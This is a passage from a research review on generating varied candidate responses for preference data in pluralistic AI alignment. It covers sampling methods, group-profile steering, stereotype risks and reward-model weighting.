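This design requires the developer to know the relevant features and the reward to be linear in them. The generator must be able to write responses with whatever combinations of features the design specifies, and the developer must solve a separate design problem for every prompt. If the features are the thousands of numbers in a language model's internal representation, the design spreads the variation between responses over thousands of directions, most of which may not matter to anyone. Kim and colleagues' main experiments test on-policy training, not this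 design.

### Other sources of variety

NC sampling is much simpler, and a reanalysis of metaphors about time suggests why asking for several answers at once might work. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a single metaphor, but 132 of the 750 responses offered several. Those lists supplied most of the variety, since 26 of the 37 images never appeared in a response that gave only one. Among the 617 responses that gave a single metaphor, 85% used a river, and the images were about as varied as a set of 1.9 equally common images. Across all responses, that number was 6.2. Models can therefore list alternatives that they would rarely give as their only answer. However, five of the models produced most of the lists, and a response with an unusual image does not necessarily express an unusual value.

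A developer could also ask the model for several answers, each with an estimated probability, and keep some of the less likely ones. This might find replies that NC sampling misses, since a model asked for "diverse values" may produce only the best-known contrasts. But an answer can be unlikely because it is wrong or odd, and the model's estimates may not match how often it would actually give each answer. The developer would still have to check whether any of the unlikely condolences affirmed faith.

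Some models' responses lean differently in Hindi, so Zhang and colleagues suggest generating responses in another language and translating them. They leave this for future work.

Jiang and colleagues concluded from their Hivemind study that lasting variety requires changes to training. Schaeffer and colleagues dispute this because the study's evidence was that one sampling method failed to increase variety. In their own tests, prompting did increase it. Training could still make variety more dependable, but the developer has to choose what to reward, and a reward based on distance between embeddings can miss differences in values.

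Training can also have side effects. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* adds a training round to teach the model to address the user as an assistant instead of speaking as one of the people affected by the user's question.

**Steering by group profile.** A developer could ask a model to respond as a particular group would want, instead of asking for variety in general. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) tested a way to do this without labels from the group. The method starts with random guesses about how the group would answer a set of questions, then revises them until a base model can predict each answer from the others as well as possible. The resulting answers go into the prompt as examples.

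With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, these examples worked about as well as examples with human labels:

| Test | Inferred labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions by country | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Opinions by US political affiliation | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| Preferences by style of interaction | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Open-ended answers for US political groups (score out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.44 |

Writing open-ended answers is the task closest to generating a candidate set, and there a language model did the scoring.

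The averages hide large differences between groups. On the country questions, steering helped considerably for Turkey and Jordan, but it did not help significantly for Nigeria or Russia and made the results for Brazil worse. It also did not help significantly for US Independents. Mahbub and colleagues attribute the weak results to these groups being poorly represented in the training text. For those groups, asking people the questions the model was least certain about worked better than asking the same number of arbitrary questions.

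In the opinion tests, a prediction also counts as correct if it matches the most common answer in the group, so a model could score perfectly while treating every Nigerian as holding the most common Nigerian view. Generating one response per country for preference data would repeat the mistake of assuming that people in a demographic group share a preference, when the aim is to discover disagreement.

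**Responses from group members.** People can write or edit the responses themselves, as participants did in Zhang and colleagues' exploratory study. Participants who liked none of a prompt's prepared responses could also describe an alternative. The study's platform lets people vote on one another's contributions, which produces preference data in which people, not a model, decide what the options are.

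The samples were small and unrepresentative, and the researchers used the responses to choose which values to study, not to train a model. Writing also takes much longer than choosing. Editing would be faster than writing and produce more useful pairs. If a religious mourner adds a sentence of comfort to a secular reply, the two versions differ in little else. Other members of the group could then compare them to show whether the editor's wish is widely shared.

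### Stereotypes and missing topics

The most obvious danger of asking a model to express other people's values is that it will write stereotypes. A religious mourner may choose a secular condolence over a preachy one, and the dataset will record a preference against religious replies. Banning openings that name a perspective doesn't prevent this, because a response can caricature a perspective without naming it. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models give overly uniform answers when they simulate demographic groups. The uneven results of Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the problem would be worst for the groups a model has learned least about.

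Annotators are a partial safeguard, since they can reject a bad imitation. But a rejection alone doesn't show whether the person disliked the stance or the writing. In Community Alignment, annotators explained their choices for 44% of comparisons, so a mourner could have said that a reply was preachy or that none of the replies mentioned faith. A more direct test would have members of a group compare the model's version of their view with one written by other members. If they nearly always prefer the members' version, the model's is a poor substitute.

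Someone also has to decide which differences matter. The instruction to represent "diverse values" leaves that decision to the model, optimal design leaves it to whoever lists the features, and a survey leaves it to the researchers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their exploratory study could have missed relevant values that neither the prepared responses nor the participants mentioned.

Independent sampling doesn't avoid the decision about what should vary, because the model's habits then determine it. Deliberate choices are at least open to criticism. For example, Zhang and colleagues told the model that wrote their shared prompts to avoid politics, physical health, mental or emotional health, and human rights. A prompt like "I'm struggling with a loss" would probably fall under emotional health. Annotators could raise such topics in their own prompts, but disagreement can be measured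 directly only on the shared prompts, which leave out some of the topics people are most likely to disagree about.

One candidate set can test only a limited number of differences. There are only seven ways to divide four responses into two groups. If more than seven yes-or-no features vary within a set of four, at least two of them divide the responses identically, and a developer can't separate their effects using choices from that set alone. Combining the features differently in other sets solves this, but a general request for diverse values doesn't guarantee different combinations.

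### Quality and weighting

Responses written to contrast may be lower in quality. The default response was popular in the survey, perhaps because of its values or because it was more natural and useful when the model did not have to represent a perspective. Researchers had also picked the survey's alternatives by hand for being distinct and plausible, whereas NC responses in a large dataset are not picked by hand.

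When annotators often choose the default response, the data also shows less about their preferences among the other responses. If Community Alignment's annotators behaved like the American survey participants, they would choose the default in about six in ten first-turn sets. Those sets would show that the annotator preferred the default to each of the three NC responses, but not which of the three they liked best. Asking for a second choice would recover some of this information.

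Leaving the default out, as the later turns do, avoids the problem, but the reward model is then trained on fewer of the responses that the language model ordinarily writes and may score them less accurately. Combining both kinds, as in the half-and-half mixture that Kim and colleagues propose, is a reasonable compromise.

Even if all the responses are equally good, changing their mix can change which one a single reward model ranks highest. For example, NC sampling could lead the model to rank the gently spiritual condolence above the secular one just by making devotional replies more common. A developer who adds variety to learn about a minority may therefore also change which responses everyone receives.

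There is no particular reason to consider the original mix fair, however. Sometimes one response would beat every other in a majority vote. Chen and colleagues prove that, with the method they study, no fixed mix always makes that response the most probable. For any particular set of preferences, some mix does, but choosing it requires already knowing something about those preferences.

A better solution is to treat collecting data and combining preferences as separate decisions. The developer can collect a varied set of responses, then either weight the comparisons as if each kind of response had appeared in some other proportion or train a preference model that directly predicts the preference between each pair. Halpern and colleagues describe a third option, which is to fit a small ensemble of reward functions whose combined choices match the disagreement in the data. All three methods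 work only for responses that people have compared.
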